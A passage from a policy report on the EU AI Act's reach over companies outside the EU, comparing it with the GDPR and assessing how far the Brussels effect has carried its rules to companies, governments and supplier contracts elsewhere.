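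The Act gives regulators similar leverage. In September 2026, after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the EU can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). National authorities can take comparable steps against AI systems. Regulators can also easily enforce the Act against EU companies that import or resell a foreign system. Once the high-risk rules apply, importers will have to check, before putting a system on the market, that its foreign provider has appointed a representative.

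Many foreign providers also have business in the EU that they could lose. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in Dublin, and a company with European subscribers or business customers usually has contracts and incoming payments there. Whether a regulator can seize a particular asset depends on national law and on which company in the group owns it, but these firms could not copy Clearview without giving up a large market.

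Restricting market access works poorly in two situations. If a developer has released a model's weights for download, the Commission can order it to withdraw the model, but thousands of people may already have copies. And a company covered only by the output rule has no product on the EU market to withdraw. If the Indian firm ignored a German regulator, the regulator could in practice only put pressure on the employer that buys the firm's rankings, to the extent that the employer has its own duties under the Act or other laws. That may well work with a large German employer, which has lawyers to advise it and a reputation to protect, but would hardly work with an individual who had bought a single report.

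### Opposition from the US government

The US government cannot exempt an American company from the Act, but it can retaliate against the EU for enforcing it. When the European Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. That fine was under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, not the AI Act. It suggests that the Commission is willing to fine a large American company despite such threats. But the Commission might hesitate to start a second dispute, particularly over a new law whose limits no court has tested.

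Civil-society groups and researchers have urged the Commission not to hesitate to enforce the Act. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind a letter to the Commission, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. A later open letter, which Uuk summarises, asked EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

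The Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections may reduce the pressure from Washington. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will be more open to a global agreement on AI. But Trump, who made the threat over the Google fine, is still president. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by January, it will do so within the six months Touzet described and before anyone knows how the new Congress will respond.

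## How does the Act's reach compare with the GDPR's, and do its rules spread worldwide?

The GDPR has applied to many companies outside the EU since 2018. The Act also applies to foreign companies, but its criteria for covering them are different, so a company can fall under one law and not the other.

| | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What it regulates | The processing of personal data | AI systems and general-purpose AI models |
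| What links a foreign company to the EU | It processes data as part of the activities of an EU establishment, offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there | It offers AI in the EU, uses AI at an EU branch, or has an AI system whose output someone uses in the EU |
| Who needs a representative in the EU | Companies with no EU establishment that offer goods or services to people there or monitor them, except for occasional, low-risk processing | Third-country providers of high-risk systems (from December 2027) and of most general-purpose models |

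The GDPR's rules on foreign companies are in its Articles 3 and 27. According to its recitals, a foreign company does not offer goods or services to people in the EU just because they can open its website. There must be signs that it means to serve them, such as prices in euros or references to European customers. The Brussels Times article therefore overstates the law when it says the GDPR reached any company that "touched the data of people in the EU". A Peruvian hotel that advertises only in Peru and charges in soles is probably outside the GDPR, even if someone books a room from Madrid.

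Read literally, the Act's output rule has no such targeting test, so in that respect the Act is wider than the GDPR. Slaughter and May warn that this could be "an open-ended risk" for providers outside the EU. If the courts required the intention mentioned in Recital 22, the two laws would be much closer in reach.

Even then, the Act would cover some companies that the GDPR does not. The Indian firm that ranks job applicants for a German employer falls under the output rule. The GDPR probably does not bind the firm directly, because the firm does not offer the applicants goods or services or track their behaviour. The employer must still impose data protection duties on the firm by contract.

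The GDPR is wider in other ways. It covers a Lisbon company that handles only Brazilian customers' data, whereas the Act does not cover an EU developer that sells and uses its AI only outside the EU. The GDPR also applies to an online shop in Canada that delivers to France, even if the shop uses no AI.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that EU AI law would probably lack "a high degree of extraterritoriality". They were asking whether the EU could press other governments into passing similar laws, for example through equivalency clauses. Their prediction is therefore compatible with the view of lawyers who stress how broad the output rule is, and the draft the paper examined already contained that rule. The GDPR gives governments a reason to pass similar laws, because companies can send personal data more easily to a country whose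 protections the Commission has judged adequate. The Act has no comparable scheme for AI, so it can reach a wide range of foreign companies while putting less pressure on their governments than the GDPR does.

### Legal reach and the Brussels effect

A Californian company that marks AI-generated images for its users in France is obeying the Act. If it also marks them for users in Chile because one system is easier to run than two, it is voluntarily following EU rules where they do not apply. This spread of EU rules is called the Brussels effect.

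Writers do not always separate the Act's legal reach from its wider influence. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, complains that people use the term "Brussels effect" loosely, and counts direct legal reach as the first of four such effects. The others, according to a summary on the website AI World, are voluntary adoption by companies, copying by legislatures and incorporation into international standards. The list helps measure the EU's total influence, but only legal reach determines whether a company must comply.

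Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. She says it depends on five conditions. The EU market must be too valuable for companies to abandon, and the EU must have the expertise and powers to enforce its rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere, so that a product that meets them is legal in other markets too. They must also apply to something that cannot easily leave the EU, such as its consumers, rather than to capital, which an investor can shift to Singapore. Finally, selling one version everywhere must be cheaper or easier than making a separate one for the EU, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility.

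The effect is de facto when these conditions lead companies to follow EU rules outside the EU, and de jure when governments write similar rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already meets EU standards at home may lobby its government to impose them on domestic rivals. But Siegmann and Anderljung found that researchers had shown this happening for only one EU regulation, an environmental management scheme.

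Bradford's theory may not fit the Act very well. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, points out that the Act is largely procedural and open-ended, partly because nobody knows how AI will develop. A foreign manufacturer can copy a definite standard, such as a limit on a chemical in toys, but a duty to run a risk-management process leaves much more to decide. Crum therefore expects regulators in different countries to learn from one another instead of simply following the EU.

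### Which AI products were likely to follow EU rules?

Siegmann and Anderljung break a company's choice into two decisions. The company first decides whether the EU market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product elsewhere too or keep a separate version for other markets. The de facto effect occurs only if the company stays and sells the compliant version outside the EU.

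The second decision depends partly on how early in development the two versions would have to diverge. A company can add a notice to a chatbot for European users in an afternoon, but if the rules affect how it builds and tests a system, it may have to maintain two systems in parallel. Much of the cost of compliance is also one-time, so a company that already complies in Europe can do the same elsewhere fairly cheaply. The Commission's impact assessment estimated that the high-risk requirements would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a system, and an earlier study for the Commission put the figure at up to 17%.

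Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected the strongest effect among high-risk systems sold by multinational companies, including medical devices, some software for managing workers and some legal technology. They thought an effect was less likely for credit scoring and many government systems, whose markets are more regional. A company that already builds a separate scoring system for each country saves little by using the EU version everywhere. They also expected little effect from the bans, since a company can withdraw a banned product from Europe.

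In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Engler predicted that the transparency rules for chatbots would lead to disclosure on most websites and apps worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung expected only a very weak effect because companies can easily limit a notice to Europe, though they thought that removing it elsewhere might come to look dishonest.

The final Act goes further than the draft they were discussing, which mainly required companies to notify people. Providers now have to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, and Slaughter and May report that Anthropic has responded by watermarking its models' text worldwide. Anthropic explicitly linked the decision to the Act, but Slaughter and May suggest that the computing cost of running different models in different regions may have mattered more. That cost would still support Bradford's theory, because it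 is an example of non-divisibility. This is the clearest case so far of the Act's requirements spreading beyond Europe, though it involves only one company and one requirement.

### What company disclosures show

The broadest evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 of them. Only 13% say they align with a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cite the Act. The report says that "nearly half" of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU, and Hajdari's Euronews article gives the figure as 47%.

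These percentages are shares of shares. About 386 companies align with a framework, about 205 of them cite the Act, and about 96 of those are from outside the EU. That is 3% of the sample. (One page of the report gives 28.7% instead of 13%, but this is probably a misprint, since the text below it puts companies without a framework at nearly nine in ten.)

The "nearly half" figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because more than three-quarters of the companies in the sample are from outside the EU. The report's European group, which excludes the UK, contains 676 companies. Even if all of them were in the EU, about 16% of EU companies would cite the Act, compared with about 4% of the rest. The Act is clearly known abroad, but companies in the EU are roughly four times as likely to cite it.

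About a third of the 96 companies are American, according to Hajdari. The figures do not show how many of the 96 adopted the Act voluntarily, since it binds many companies based outside the EU anyway. The Thomson Reuters Foundation describes the effect as "concentrated where market incentives to align are strongest", but the companies with the strongest incentives usually have European customers and are therefore also the most likely to be bound. The foundation and UNESCO even interpret the Act's lead over voluntary frameworks as a sign that companies are more likely to follow rules with legal force. To isolate the Brussels effect, researchers would have to check whether companies apply the Act to products they sell only outside the EU.

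A company can also cite the Act without following it. The foundation used a language model to extract statements from companies' public documents, had people check at least 10% of the sample, and invited the companies to correct the results. This is a reasonable way to find out what companies disclose, but it is not an audit. Only 12.4% of the whole sample report a policy of human oversight for their AI systems, and human oversight is one of the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI. The method can also miss companies that follow the Act but publish nothing about it.

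### Products changed or withheld in Europe

Some companies confine their changes to Europe. The contributor to The Brussels Times writes that American firms have redesigned only their EU-facing services or made Europe-specific versions, but names no products. Others delay or withhold products in the EU. In June 2024, Apple said it would delay its Apple Intelligence features there, and it brought them to European iPhones the following spring. Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU. Both cases show that large companies will treat Europe separately when they consider EU rules too burdensome. Neither shows how companies respond to the AI Act, because Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act and Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about data protection.

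A survey in The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs* found that 60% of firms in the EU and the UK reported delayed access to the most advanced AI models. The association lobbies for the app industry. Its survey covered EU-style technology rules in general and combined EU firms with British ones, so the figure is weak evidence about the Act in particular.

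Slaughter and May expect that the Act could have the same result, for the same reason that Anthropic's watermark spread. If a company can comply only by changing the model itself, and separate regional models are too expensive, it has to change the model for everyone or keep the product out of Europe. The expense of separate models therefore produces a Brussels effect only if the company thinks Europe is worth the change.

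The EU has also weakened the effect by postponing its high-risk rules, a delay of 12 to 16 months according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Siegmann and Anderljung expected the strongest effect among high-risk systems, so their main prediction remains untested. Until the rules apply, a company designing hiring software has less reason to build the EU requirements into every version of its product.

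### Governments that copied the Act, and those that did not

Few governments have copied the Act. In *Burying the Brussels Effect*, Bologa, a researcher at the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, identifies Peru as the exception because it has two AI laws that echo the Act. She found similar bills only in Canada and Brazil. Canada's died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Brazil's Senate approved a bill with risk tiers in late 2024, but the law firm Slaughter and May still listed it as a bill in September 2026.

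South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, borrows the EU's emphasis on risk and transparency. But according to Bologa, it does not require outside audits before a system goes on the market, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. Norway is adopting the EU Act itself, but as a member of the European Economic Area, it takes on much of the EU's market law regardless.

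Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand have preferred lighter or voluntary rules. Switzerland plans targeted changes to its existing laws, and the US federal government has turned against this kind of regulation. Bologa reports several explanations for this reluctance: the Act is complicated, companies bear its costs before a product earns anything, and the EU acted before international negotiations had produced common rules. Many governments also see more benefit than risk in AI, a view that was less of an obstacle when they were copying the EU's privacy law.

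Governments can pass similar laws without copying the EU. New York City regulated automated hiring tools in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, almost a year before the EU's transparency rules began to apply. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether a government is following the EU or responding to the same problem.

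Slaughter and May note that governments are now more concerned with the cyber risks of the most capable models and with testing them before release. The US has set up a voluntary scheme that gives the federal government early access to such models. The Act mostly leaves testing to the companies, so it is a less obvious template for rules on pre-release testing than for rules on hiring software.

### Requirements that spread through contracts

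The Act's requirements also reach suppliers outside its scope through their contracts with EU customers. Besides the audit clauses mentioned earlier, Okoro and Radeljić describe contracts that require a supplier to report incidents or compensate the customer for losses. The customer may also ask for evidence of data quality, testing, human oversight and security, and a supplier that refuses may lose the contract.

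The Act itself encourages this. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with most companies that supply tools, services or components for the system. The agreement must set out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppose a firm in Nairobi tests models for a Dutch maker of hiring software. The firm may have no duties as a provider or deployer, but from December 2027 its Dutch customer will need such an agreement with it.

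Small suppliers may struggle to provide what their customers want. Okoro and Radeljić point out that a company using someone else's AI may not be able to get the necessary documents, because the vendor treats them as trade secrets or the contract doesn't entitle the company to them. They recommend that EU customers keep their demands proportionate to the supplier's role. The Nairobi firm could also find it easier to keep the same test records for its Kenyan and American customers. Its contract with one Dutch company would then have spread part of the Act to work unrelated to Europe.
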